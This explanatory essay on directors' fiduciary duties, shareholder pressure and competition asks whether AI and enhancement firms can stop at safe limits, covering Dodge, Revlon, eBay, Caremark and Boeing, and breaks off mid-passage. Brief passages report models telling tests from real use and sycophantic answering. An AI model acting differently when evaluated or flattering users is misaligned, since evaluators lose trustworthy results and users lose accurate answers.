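# Director duties, competition and whether firms can stop at safe limits in AI and human enhancement

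## What does stopping at a safe limit mean, and what could prevent a firm from doing it?

Companies that develop risky technologies, such as advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and human enhancement, sometimes reach a point where going further becomes unsafe or stops doing people any good. Human enhancement means using drugs, implants or genetic methods to raise the abilities of healthy people. Lawyers, economists and company heads disagree about whether a firm can stop at such a point. Those who doubt it usually argue either that directors have a legal duty to make as much money as they can for shareholders, or that rivals will carry on regardless.

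Suppose a company's board has a new AI model ready to sell, but late tests have raised serious concern that it could give real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. The testers cannot tell how much. Three more months of work might settle the matter, and a rival is perhaps four months behind. If the board waits, the company loses most of its lead and the revenue that lead would bring, and the rival may then release a similar model without running the tests at all. A company with a memory drug for healthy adults faces much the same choice if a few volunteers in its trial develop an unexplained heart rhythm. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described a similar case, where a board must decide whether a very advanced model is safe or whether to "hold off for a couple of months to do extra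 tests".

AI companies now face this choice in public. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in AI capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two months later Anthropic, the company he runs, raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. Sam Altman, who heads its competitor OpenAI, said the same month that more caution was now needed. OpenAI had postponed its own share sale but still planned to go ahead with it.

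### Restraint and its forms

Restraint means choosing to stop, delay, withhold or slow a technology, or to spend more on safety, even though this lowers the firm's expected profit. A company that shelves a product because nobody would buy it is making an ordinary commercial decision, and so is one that repairs a fault because lawsuits would cost more than the repair. The distinction is hard to draw in practice, since nobody can forecast exactly what a reputation for caution is worth, and executives may present the same delay to investors as good business and to the public as a sacrifice.

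The most complete form of restraint is not to build the technology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. A milder form is delay, and Lotz (2026) reports an example in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A firm can also finish a product and withhold it from sale, or sell it with limits on who may use it and for what. A firm that withholds a model from sale can still use it internally. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that leading AI companies have more capable systems inside the company than the public can use. A company that does this forgoes sales revenue but keeps some of the benefit, along with whatever risk internal use carries.

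Finally, a firm can keep to its schedule and put more money, staff or computing power into safety. Extra safety work requires a budget, a delay may lose the firm its lead over a rival, and not building means giving up the whole market. A firm that can fund extra safety work may therefore be unable to bear the loss of the market.

### Safe limits and beneficial limits

A safe limit is the point beyond which further development or release adds more risk of serious harm than the available safeguards can handle. The limit therefore depends on the safeguards as much as on the technology. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released them with additional safeguards. Those safeguards may or may not have been enough, but the reasoning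 fits the definition, because a model that is too dangerous to release with weak safeguards may be acceptable with stronger ones. A delay can therefore be worthwhile if the company uses the time to improve its safeguards.

Some companies try to fix the limit in advance by setting risk thresholds, which separate acceptable from unacceptable risk and trigger particular measures when a model crosses them. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. But it is hard to know when a model has crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and that test results often fail to predict behaviour after release. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability targets, but AI developers cannot yet give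 comparable assurances. The board in the example therefore has no clear line to apply, and has to weigh a doubt of uncertain size against a fairly good estimate of what three months of lost sales would cost.

A beneficial limit is the point beyond which a technology stops making people better off on balance, even if no accident happens. A chatbot may work much as its designers intended and still leave its users worse at making their own decisions. Bengio and colleagues discuss automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and sycophancy, the tendency of some models to give answers that match a user's stated preferences at the expense of accuracy. They describe the evidence on AI companions and mental health as mixed, and few studies have followed users for long. Sales are a poor guide to whether a product has passed this limit, because people may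 hand work to an AI system for convenience, whatever happens to their skills over the following years.

A technology can reach its safe limit before or after its beneficial one. A memory drug could pass every medical test and still leave its users no better off if they take it only to keep up with colleagues who also take it. Another technology could offer large benefits but be too dangerous to release with present safeguards. A company that promises to stop at safe limits has not promised to stop at beneficial ones, and it has far fewer tests for detecting when it has reached a beneficial limit.

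### Why the firm's accounts leave out part of the harm

Both limits concern harm to people, while a company's accounts record money. Economists use the term externality for a cost or benefit of a firm's activity that falls on others and does not enter the firm's accounts. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) gives the example of the old London fog, which was largely smoke from millions of people burning coal and other dirty fuels, and which went away after environmental regulation came in. A factory owner paid for coal and wages but not for the harm the smoke did to the neighbours' health. An owner who switched to a cleaner fuel would have paid more and still breathed everyone else's smoke.

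AI produces externalities of the same kind. Bengio and colleagues point out that when someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the psychological and social harm falls on the victim. Companies have less reason to pay for prevention when harm is spread across many people, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source. Some externalities are benefits. For example, a company that publishes a new safety technique helps every rival that adopts it but cannot charge them for it.

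Courts can make companies pay compensation for some of the harm they cause. It is uncertain how well this will work for AI, because developers, application builders and users all contribute to the outcome and a victim may struggle to show which design choice caused the damage. Strine, a former Chief Justice of Delaware, raises a broader doubt, arguing that shareholders often recover their whole investment and more from companies that never make good the damage their products cause. He lists tobacco, asbestos and leaded gasoline among the harmful products that companies have sold for profit. He therefore rejects as nonsense the view, common in corporate law scholarship, that shareholders are "residual claimants" who profit only once the company has met every legitimate claim against it. If that view were true, shareholders would have good reason to worry about harm to strangers.

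In the board's case, the company would bear nearly all the losses from waiting, whereas a biological attack would mostly harm people outside the company.

### Who decides in a company

A company's shareholders elect its directors, who form the board and appoint the chief executive and other senior managers to run the business from day to day. In the United States, relations among these groups are governed by the law of the state where the company is incorporated, even if its headquarters are elsewhere. That state is very often Delaware. According to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics*, more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, are incorporated there, as are nearly 70% of the companies that first sold shares to the public in the United States in 2025.

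The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a corporation's business and affairs under the management or direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Open Casebook, an online law text, states that every American state has an equivalent provision and that shareholders have no right to manage daily operations. According to the state's *The Delaware Way*, the board makes long-term plans and hires and fires executives, but some major transactions also need shareholders' consent.

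Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act carefully and loyally for the corporation and its shareholders. What this duty requires when profit and safety conflict is disputed. Delaware's corporate statute governs only the relationship between a company's shareholders and its directors and officers, according to the state's introduction, *About Delaware's General Corporation Law*. Rules on how safe a medicine or an AI model must be therefore have to come from other laws.

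A shareholder therefore cannot order the board to release the doubtful model next week. The shareholder can complain, sell their shares, sue over an alleged breach of duty, or vote for different directors at the next election.

### Two explanations, and how they join

The legal explanation for why firms cannot stop starts from that fiduciary duty. On the shareholder primacy view, directors must run the company for its shareholders' financial benefit and may serve others only as a means to it. Waiting three months costs the shareholders money, so on this view a board that waited purely to protect strangers would breach its duty, even if every director wanted to stop.

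Competition could keep a firm from stopping even if its directors had no legal duty to continue. Bengio and colleagues observe that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Governments that see AI as a strategic contest face a similar trade-off when competing with other countries. Directors may also conclude that waiting would achieve nothing because a rival's model would create the same danger a few months later.

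Directors' legal duties and competition could each prevent a firm from stopping without the other. If the founder of a solvent company owns every share and is its only director, no other shareholder can sue her for giving up profit, but she still loses customers if a rival gets to market first. A company with a strong patent and a ten-year lead over its competitors faces no market pressure to hurry, but if the law did require directors to maximise profit, its board would still have to sell the product.

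Directors' duties and competition also call for different remedies. A clause in the company's charter might free directors from a duty to maximise profit, but it would not reduce the threat from a rival. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competitor at once, would address that threat. Even a board with a strict duty to maximise profit could then stop, because continuing would be against the rules for every firm. Arguments about corporate restraint often go wrong because they do not distinguish between what directors may do, what they must do and what the market rewards them for doing.

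Strine (2025), in *Confronting AI’s Ethical Mirror Test*, gives the clearest account of how shareholder power and competition work together. He argues that without strong legal boundaries, competitors willing to risk harm to others set the pace for business leaders who want to do the right thing. Shareholders then demand that the more scrupulous company keep up, and its leaders' resolve "inevitably erodes". Standards across the industry fall to the least responsible level consistent with high profits. Shareholders can press this demand because they hold most of the power over board elections.

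In his companion article, Strine writes that many of these shareholders are large institutions that invest other people's savings. In his view, the institutions' own incentives push them towards short-term profit, so they press managers to deliver returns at once or lose their jobs. This may hurt the savers, who are also the taxpayers, consumers and neighbours who suffer when companies shift costs onto society. He compares the result to a badly refereed soccer match, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half.

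This argument doesn't depend on a legal duty to maximise profit, because shareholders can put pressure on directors through their votes alone. Strine notes that shareholders still have most of the say over who the directors are, even in companies whose directors must by law consider the public as well as investors. Directors can therefore be legally free to hold a model back and still expect to lose their seats for doing so.

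It is unclear how strong the effect is. Strine reasons from the record of past industries but doesn't measure how often or how quickly firms give in, and "inevitably" is a stronger word than that record can support. NPR quotes Tallarita predicting similar pressure at Anthropic now that the public can trade its shares, because safety decisions that hurt profits will move the share price and give investors reason to object. Amodei agrees that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but maintains that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that rivals copy responsible practices when these attract good staff. He has an obvious interest in being believed, but outsiders can check his claim against what the company does.

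Some companies can also weaken the pressure investors exert through board elections by letting founders or independent trustees choose most of the directors. This protects the directors' seats, but the company still faces a rival and still needs money. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Investors who cannot vote out a cautious board can still invest in its competitor instead.

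## Must directors maximise shareholder value, and can they be sued for holding back?

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must act for the benefit of its shareholders, but a shareholder who sues because the board held back a dangerous product will nearly always lose. Judges have worked out the duties that directors owe to shareholders case by case, since Delaware's corporate statute does not define them. Lawyers still argue about what three of the best-known cases established.

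### Dodge, Revlon and eBay

The oldest of these cases is the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). The Ford Motor Company made a profit of nearly $60 million in the year to July 1916, but Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the shares, stopped the special dividends that had paid shareholders $41 million since 1911. He planned to cut the price of a car from $440 to $360 and to spend the company's cash on doubling its plant and building an iron smelter. The price cut alone would cost the company at least $48 million in a year. John and Horace Dodge, who together owned a tenth of the shares, asked the courts to order a dividend and forbid the expansion. *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (Bainbridge, 2023) points out that they had their own motive, since they had founded a rival car company in 1913 and were using their Ford dividends to build it up.

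Ford's testimony gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public. He could have argued instead that cheaper cars and a bigger factory would eventually earn more. The court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit, and that directors may choose how to pursue that purpose but may not replace it with another. A company can build a hospital for its workers, since that is incidental to the business, but it cannot adopt a general plan to benefit mankind at the shareholders' expense.

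The court upheld the order to pay a dividend but refused to stop the expansion. It said that "the judges are not business experts" and that nobody could reliably estimate what a larger business would earn in the long run. Ford therefore kept his factory and his lower prices. The dividend was possible only because the company had so much spare cash. The court calculated that nearly $30 million would have remained even if the company had paid for all the planned building at once. Roe (2021) adds that Ford Motor then had a highly profitable monopoly, so its owner could afford to be generous in a way that close rivals would have punished.

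The second case began in 1985, when Pantry Pride offered $45 a share to take over the cosmetics maker Revlon, whose board thought the price too low. According to Quimbee's *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc*, the board's defences included offering shareholders notes, a form of company debt, in exchange for up to 10 million of their shares. As the bidding rose, the directors agreed to sell to an investment firm, Forstmann Little, and gave it protection against competing offers. They did so partly because Forstmann promised to support the value of the notes, whose holders were threatening to sue.

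In *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an order blocking these arrangements. It held that once a company is for sale or its break-up has become inevitable, directors turn from "defenders of the corporate bastion to auctioneers" (quoted in Terrell, 2024, *Revlon in Review*) and must seek the best price for shareholders. The court also said that the board of a company that is not for sale may consider other groups, provided there are "rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders".

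In the third case, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster wanted to keep craigslist from making more money. They ran the website, which published nearly all its classified advertisements free of charge. The auction company eBay bought 28.4% of craigslist in 2004 and launched a competing site three years later. Newmark and Buckmaster, who owned the rest, responded with three measures. They adopted a "poison pill", which in this case restricted eBay from buying more shares and made its existing ones harder to sell. They changed the system of board elections so that eBay could no longer choose a director by itself. They also offered new shares on terms that eBay declined, so its stake fell to 24.9%.

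In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, the judge, Chandler (2010), cancelled the poison pill and the share offer but left the election change in place. Newmark and Buckmaster had defended the pill as a way to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. Chandler admired their wish to serve communities, but held that directors who choose a for-profit company and accept millions of dollars from an investor must promote the company's value for stockholders.

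The ruling was narrower than that sentence suggests. Voss (2010), in *The eBay Decision*, notes that no Delaware court had previously examined a poison pill at a privately owned company. Chandler's decision did not rest on corporate purpose alone, because he found that the two men's real motive was to punish eBay and that the pill was a poor means to their stated aim. He did not order craigslist to charge for its advertisements. He added that there would have been nobody to object if the two men had been the only stockholders affected.

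### The dispute over what these cases establish

The law professor Lynn Stout was the best-known critic of the view that directors must maximise profit. Her 2008 essay *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* attributes much of the belief that corporations exist only to make money for shareholders to that decision. In a debate with Jonathan Macey, *Dodge v. Ford and the Proper Purpose of a Corporation* (Stout and Macey, 2008), she argued that no modern jurisdiction follows the rule. Macey replied that maximising shareholder wealth is a valid legal goal and an ethical requirement, even where nobody can enforce it in practice.

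In *The Myth of Maximizing Shareholder Value*, Stout concludes that managers of public companies have no enforceable duty to maximise shareholder value and may pursue any lawful objective, such as benefiting the wider society. This argument depends heavily on the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that informed, disinterested directors acting in good faith made a proper decision, and so leave that decision alone.

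Bainbridge answers her objections to *Dodge* in turn, including that the passage on profit was an aside, that the case is too old to matter, and that it applies only to people who control small private companies. He concludes that *Dodge* was good law in 1919 and still is. Miller (2023), in *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation*, goes further and says that a lawyer who told a client otherwise would commit malpractice. He lists Delaware judges from several decades who have stated the rule, and quotes the scholar David Yosifon, who writes that they "make no bones about" it.

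Leo Strine, the former Chief Justice, is among those judges. Rhee (2018) quotes him as saying that the duty of loyalty requires "a good faith strategy to maximize profits for the stockholders". The blog version of Bainbridge's article, *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (2022), quotes Strine accusing other scholars of pretending that directors need not make stockholder welfare their sole end. Strine does not think the law as it stands protects the public. He wants people to see the duty clearly so that they rely on regulation rather than directors' goodwill.

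Miller disputes the claim that the duty is unenforceable. First, he thinks critics confuse the end with the means. The duty concerns the purpose for which directors act, and a decision that turns out badly, or even looks foolish at the time, does not prove a forbidden purpose. Second, shareholders have won cases against directors who had no money at stake, and Miller counts *Revlon* and *eBay* among them. He also cites a 1989 case over the sale of the food and tobacco company RJR Nabisco, whose directors argued that only financial self-interest could count as bad faith. The judge, William Allen, rejected this, saying that "greed is not the only human emotion" that can lead a director astray. Miller suggests that such cases are rare because people who breach their duties usually do so for their own gain.

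Miller is harshest on the argument that directors can always claim to have had the long term in mind, which he thinks is advice fit for a mobster. To make that claim, a board that had really meant to sacrifice its shareholders' interests would have to falsify its minutes, bring its lawyers into the fraud and lie under oath.

Miller and Bainbridge are more accurate than Stout on what Delaware judges have said the law is, but Stout's account is closer to what happens when a shareholder sues over an ordinary business decision. Lipshaw (2021) calls statements about maximising shareholder wealth "meaningless" rather than right or wrong, because the business judgment rule justifies almost any use of a company's surplus that has some stated connection to the company's interests. But the duty does affect directors who take legal advice and mean to follow it, because they need a reason for restraint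 that they honestly believe serves shareholders. It therefore constrains them more than directors who are willing to give a reason they don't believe.

The duty also gives directors more freedom than the word "maximise" implies, because they can count gains far in the future. Miller explains that spending money today serves shareholders if directors expect the future gains, discounted to their present value, to exceed the cost. Suppose extra safety work costs $100 million now and saves the company $200 million in ten years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the saving is worth about $123 million today, so the work pays for itself. At 10%, it is worth about $77 million, so the work loses money. Two honest boards could choose different rates, reach opposite decisions and both comply with the law.

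### Britain, Canada and changes in American states

Section 172 of the United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 is close to the Delaware position. Directors must act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, who in most companies are the shareholders. In doing so, they must take into account long-term consequences, employees' interests, and the effect of the business on the community and the environment. Employees and the community cannot sue directors for breaking this duty. If a company's constitution gives it purposes other than its members' benefit, directors must pursue those purposes.

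Canadian law gives a cautious board more freedom. *BCE Inc. v. 1976 Debentureholders* (2008) arose from a plan to buy BCE, the parent of the telephone company Bell Canada, largely with borrowed money. Bell Canada's existing lenders complained that the new borrowing would make their debt less valuable. The Supreme Court of Canada let the deal proceed, but held that directors owe their duty to the corporation and that no group's interests, including the shareholders', automatically come first. In 2019 Parliament wrote into the federal corporate statute that directors may consider employees, consumers, governments and the environment. A Canadian board still has to believe that withholding a product is in the company's best interests, but it doesn't have to show that every benefit eventually reaches shareholders.

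Some American states also differ from Delaware. Nevada's statute allows directors to consider customers, the community and society. Unless a company's articles provide otherwise, directors there are personally liable only for breaches involving intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Texas passed a law in 2025 that writes the business judgment rule into statute for listed companies. It also lets these companies set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of the shares, for suing on the company's behalf. At a company worth $20 billion, a 3% holding would be worth $600 million.

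Delaware amended its corporate statute in March 2025, after several prominent companies had left or threatened to leave. Macey (2025) attributes the state's difficulty partly to court opinions that weaken controlling shareholders and protect minority shareholders who do not want the protection. The amendments make it easier for transactions with directors or controlling shareholders to avoid close court review, and they narrow the range of company records that shareholders may inspect. *Ascendance of the Delaware Supreme Court* (Thompson, 2025) leaves open whether the recent decisions, legislation and departures will disrupt Delaware's long-standing pattern. The amendments do not change the purpose for which directors must act. They matter to restraint mainly because a shareholder who suspects bad faith may find it harder to obtain the emails that would prove it.

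### What a shareholder has to show in court

A shareholder who objects to a withheld product must bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf. The lost sales harm the company directly and its shareholders only through the value of their shares, so the claim belongs to the company and any damages go to it. The shareholder must have owned shares when the board made its decision, and must either ask the board to bring the claim itself or set out specific facts showing that at least half the directors could not judge that request impartially. Many suits fail at this point. Employees, customers and people whom the product might have injured cannot bring derivative suits.

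If the case goes further, the business judgment rule applies. In Chandler's summary, the court presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. It will not replace their judgment with its own if it can attribute the decision to "any rational business purpose". A deliberate choice to wait gets the same protection as a choice to act. Will (2026) describes directors' task as creating value for stockholders within the law, and calls the rule the "load-bearing wall" of corporate governance. Hamermesh and Strine (2017), in *Fiduciary Principles and Delaware Corporation Law*, explain that the rule is meant to leave directors free to take chances and make mistakes as long as their interests match those of the people who elect them, while courts examine decisions more closely when they suspect a conflict.

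A conflict of interest is therefore one way to overcome the presumption. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) illustrates this with an older case about an oil company, Sinclair, and its subsidiary Sinven, which had some outside shareholders. Sinclair made Sinven pay large dividends, but every share received the same amount, so the court applied the business judgment rule. When Sinclair released itself from a contract with Sinven, it gained something the other shareholders did not, so the court required proof that the transaction was fair. By the same reasoning, a board that delays a product for safety is unlikely to fail this test, though a judge would examine the decision much more closely if most of the directors owned shares in a rival that would profit from the delay.

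A shareholder can also try to prove that the directors failed to inform themselves, acted in bad faith, or wasted the company's assets. Directors act in bad faith if they knowingly act against the company's interests or knowingly ignore their duties. A decision counts as waste if it is so extreme that no rational business purpose could explain it. Miller quotes William Allen's warning that directors are not liable just because a judge thinks their decision was "stupid" or even "egregious", if the board followed a rational process or tried in good faith to advance the company's interests.

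Directors rarely pay damages even for carelessness. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting with almost no preparation. The following year, the legislature allowed companies to adopt exculpation clauses, charter provisions that free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, and most large companies now have one. These clauses do not cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal gain, and they do not prevent a court from blocking a transaction.

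### Do ordinary companies already protect cautious directors?

Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that directors need a special legal form to protect them from profit-minded shareholders, and gives four reasons why an ordinary corporation already does.

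First, directors may take safety seriously because they believe unsafe AI is bad for business. An accident can bring lawsuits, regulatory action and bad publicity, which a young company may not survive. This reason justifies a great deal of ordinary caution, but it is weaker for harm that the company may never have to pay for. It is weaker still at a beneficial limit, because people may keep buying the product, and directors would then struggle to explain how withdrawing it helps shareholders.

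Weiss's second reason is the business judgment rule, and here the case law supports him. To challenge a decision by an informed board without conflicts, plaintiffs must show bad faith or waste, and they seldom have the evidence. Weiss accepts that directors remain exposed to liability if they openly admit to putting other interests ahead of shareholders'. He also warns that misleading investors about how directors weigh safety against profit could be securities fraud. If a company tells investors that a delay is good business but tells the public that it is a sacrifice, the public statement could become evidence in a shareholder's suit, and the statement to investors could be fraudulent if it is untrue.

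Third, a startup can ask incoming investors to promise not to sue over its judgments about safety. Delaware courts have enforced such promises in financing deals, but only if they are narrow and reasonable, and they cannot excuse an intentional breach. Weiss acknowledges that they would not protect directors who deliberately gave up shareholder wealth for safety. They are also impractical for a listed company, where thousands of people buy shares on an exchange without negotiating.

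The last reason is cultural. Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies in return for shares, depend on founders' goodwill for future deals and almost never sue them. Weiss reports that they hesitate to criticise founders even in board meetings. The disputes that reach court usually concern a financing round or a sale of the company, not product design. This account seems right for a startup with a few professional investors. The protection weakens once the company lists its shares, because pension funds and small shareholders don't depend on founders for future deals.

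Weiss's reasons show that an ordinary company can be quite cautious at little legal risk, but not that it can openly choose to make its shareholders poorer. To do that, its directors would need the shareholders' agreement, a different legal form, or a law that forbids the product.

### A product worth $2 billion in sales

Suppose an ordinary Delaware company worth $20 billion has an AI model that would bring in $2 billion in sales and $600 million in profit. Its board decides to withhold the model because it might help someone cause a disaster. If that happened, damages and lost customers would cost the company $15 billion, while the total harm to everyone would come to $200 billion. (The figures are invented.)

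Shareholders are better off if the company withholds the model when the chance of disaster is above 4%, since 4% of $15 billion is $600 million. Leaving aside what customers would gain from using the model, society is better off without it when the chance is above 0.3%, since 0.3% of $200 billion is also $600 million. If the true risk is 5%, the board's duty to shareholders and the public's safety both favour withholding the model. If it is 1%, the public would be better off without the model, but shareholders would be better off selling it. The legal duty matters most between 0.3% and 4%, and with present tests no board could say with confidence where in that range its product lies.

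Suppose directors decide to hold back after hearing from their engineers, lawyers and insurers and discussing the danger. If they record that a disaster could ruin the company and that a reputation for safety should win customers, a shareholder's suit would almost certainly fail. The court would not recalculate the risk, and the decision would stand even if the directors had put the risk at 6% and a better estimate was 1%. They could probably also say that they cared about the public. The Michigan judges let Henry Ford's expansion go ahead despite his philanthropic motives, because they were not satisfied that those motives threatened the shareholders' interests.

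If the directors withheld the same model after a ten-minute conversation, without reading any of the test results, a shareholder could argue that they were grossly negligent and so lost the protection of the business judgment rule. Even then, they would owe no damages for carelessness if the company's charter had an exculpation clause. Without one, they might have to pay, but only if the decision caused a loss, and at a true risk of 5% it would have saved the company money. The directors would be in more danger if the evidence showed that they knew they ought to read the results and deliberately didn't, because that is bad faith, which no exculpation clause excuses.

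Finally, suppose the board announces that the model would be profitable even after allowing for every lawsuit, and that it is sacrificing its shareholders for humanity's sake. The directors have then made the admission that plaintiffs usually lack. Under *Dodge* and *eBay*, they have pursued a purpose the law forbids, however admirable, and an exculpation clause would not protect them. If the risk of disaster is 2%, the shareholder could claim that the decision cost the company about $300 million, which is the $600 million in profit less an expected disaster loss of $300 million.

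It is less clear what a judge would do about it. The Michigan court ordered a dividend, and Chandler cancelled a poison pill and a share issue. Neither judgment forced a company to sell a product its directors thought dangerous, and none of the leading cases in the debate involves a product withheld for safety. A judge might award damages or, more likely, try to interpret the board's words in a way that avoided the question. The directors' lawyers would certainly advise them not to make the announcement.

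### Why a sale changes the answer

Suppose the same board decides to sell the company for cash and receives two firm offers. One buyer would pay $21 billion and keep the model off the market. The other would pay $22 billion and release it at once. While the company was independent, the directors could justify withholding the model to protect its long-term reputation and limit its liabilities. After a cash sale, the current shareholders no longer own the business, so they gain nothing from its long-term success. The board can now benefit them only by getting a higher price, so it must accept the $22 billion offer.

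Miller finds the same reasoning in *Hutton v. West Cork Railway Co.* (1883), an English case decided a century before *Revlon*. The court held that a company may be generous to people such as employees while it is in business, because this can benefit shareholders later. A company that is winding up has no such prospect and may not make payments it does not legally owe.

The rule has limits. The law firm Faegre Drinker's guide *Revlon Duties* (2022, updated June 2026) says that directors must take reasonable steps to obtain the best price available. They may therefore prefer a slightly lower bid if the higher one is likely to collapse. They can also usually refuse to sell. The duty does not normally apply when shareholders exchange their shares for shares in another widely held company, because they keep an interest in the future of the business. Bainbridge complains in *The Geography of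 Revlon-Land* that the court's auctioneer metaphor hid some serious doctrinal problems, and lawyers have argued for decades over exactly when the duty begins.

Directors who mishandle a sale seldom pay damages, because exculpation clauses protect them here too unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith. The greater risk is that a court blocks their preferred deal before it closes, as happened to Revlon's board. Once the company is sold, the new owner can immediately reverse the old board's decision to withhold the model, unless a contract or regulation prevents it.

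### Pressure that needs no lawsuit

Shareholders who cannot win in court can still vote directors out, through elections that Strine (2010) calls the corporation's "ultimate accountability mechanism". Stout described shareholder control of public companies as largely a myth, because boards have long been able to use the voting process to keep themselves in office. Her point fits a company with many small shareholders better than one where a few large institutions hold enough shares to decide a vote. Directors can also slow their removal by staggering their terms, so that only some seats come up for election each year.

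Shareholders can also put pressure on a company by threatening to sell their shares. In 2002, craigslist's third shareholder, Phillip Knowlton, began demanding that the site charge for more of its services. Chandler recounts that Knowlton's lawyer sent the other two shareholders a list of options that included "non-friendly persuasion", meaning a sale of his stake to a competitor. They resisted, and in 2004 Knowlton sold to eBay for $16 million. The two kept control because they owned the majority. In a company without a controlling owner, a large shareholder can change who runs it by selling to an impatient buyer.

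A takeover works on the same principle. If withholding the model lowers the company's market value from $21 billion to $20 billion, a bidder can offer $20.5 billion, release the model and gain $500 million. Withholding a product can carry little legal risk for a board, but blocking the bid with a poison pill carries much more, because Delaware courts review takeover defences more strictly than product decisions. Directors must show that they reasonably perceived a threat to the company and that their response was proportionate. Newmark and Buckmaster failed this test when they relied on the value of public service.

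Pay affects the decision before any shareholder complains. A chief executive with $50 million in company shares loses $5 million if news of a delay cuts the share price by 10%. Courts don't treat this as a conflict of interest, because her interests match those of the other shareholders, which is the purpose of paying her in shares. Capping what people can earn from success does not reliably solve the problem. Weiss gives the example of a safety feature that has an even chance of raising a $100 million company's value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million. An investor who owns half the company expects to gain $2.5 million from the feature. Capping that investor's return at $50 million would remove the possible gain but leave the possible loss, so the investor would expect to lose $2.5 million and have a financial reason to oppose the feature.

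A company that has to raise money faces a more immediate difficulty. Weiss observes that whoever supplies an AI developer's capital and computing power gains influence that the company's charter doesn't mention. A cloud provider, for example, can offer its chips to someone else. Weiss thinks even directors whose interests perfectly matched society's might give in to that pressure if the company would otherwise fail.

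## Can directors have a duty to stop?

Directors of a Delaware company must stop an activity once they know it breaks the law. They must also monitor the risks most central to the business and respond to serious warnings, though not necessarily by stopping. When a product is lawful but might hurt people outside the company, judges generally let the board decide whether to keep selling it.

### From Caremark to Marchand

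Lawyers call the duty to keep watch the oversight duty, or Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about Caremark International. This health-care company had paid doctors who referred patients to it, and the criminal case and related claims cost it about $250 million. Shareholders argued that the directors should have noticed. William Allen, the judge in the RJR Nabisco case, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system that lets them learn whether the company is obeying the law. He warned that such claims would be among the hardest in corporate law to win.

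The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in 2006. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) explains that directors can fail by setting up no reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it or act on its warnings. In both cases a shareholder must show bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough. But because this kind of bad faith counts as disloyalty, an exculpation clause does not protect the directors.

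Few such claims got far until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about the Texas ice cream maker Blue Bell. In 2015, listeria in its products killed three people. The company recalled everything it had made, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workers. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and its minutes recorded no discussion of the contamination that managers had been finding for years. Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that government inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this did not show the directors were monitoring food safety. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so it let the shareholders' claim go ahead.

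According to Shapira (2022), judges are beginning to readily classify compliance risks as mission critical and then examine the board's conduct more closely. A company whose main product is an advanced AI model would find it hard to argue that the model's safety was not mission critical.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Shapira's main example is Boeing, which first came under pressure from a competitor. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with new engines expected to cut fuel use by about 15%. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft to replace the 737, which dates from the 1960s. In 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, told Boeing it was about to place a large order with Airbus. Boeing soon dropped the new design and decided to put bigger engines on the 737, which would take less time and money.

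The 737 sits low on its wheels, so engineers had to mount the larger engines higher and further forward. In some manoeuvres, the plane's nose then tended to rise. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved part of the tail to push the nose down. During development, engineers let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as first planned, and at lower speeds. It still relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane carried two. A single faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push down the nose of a plane that was flying normally.

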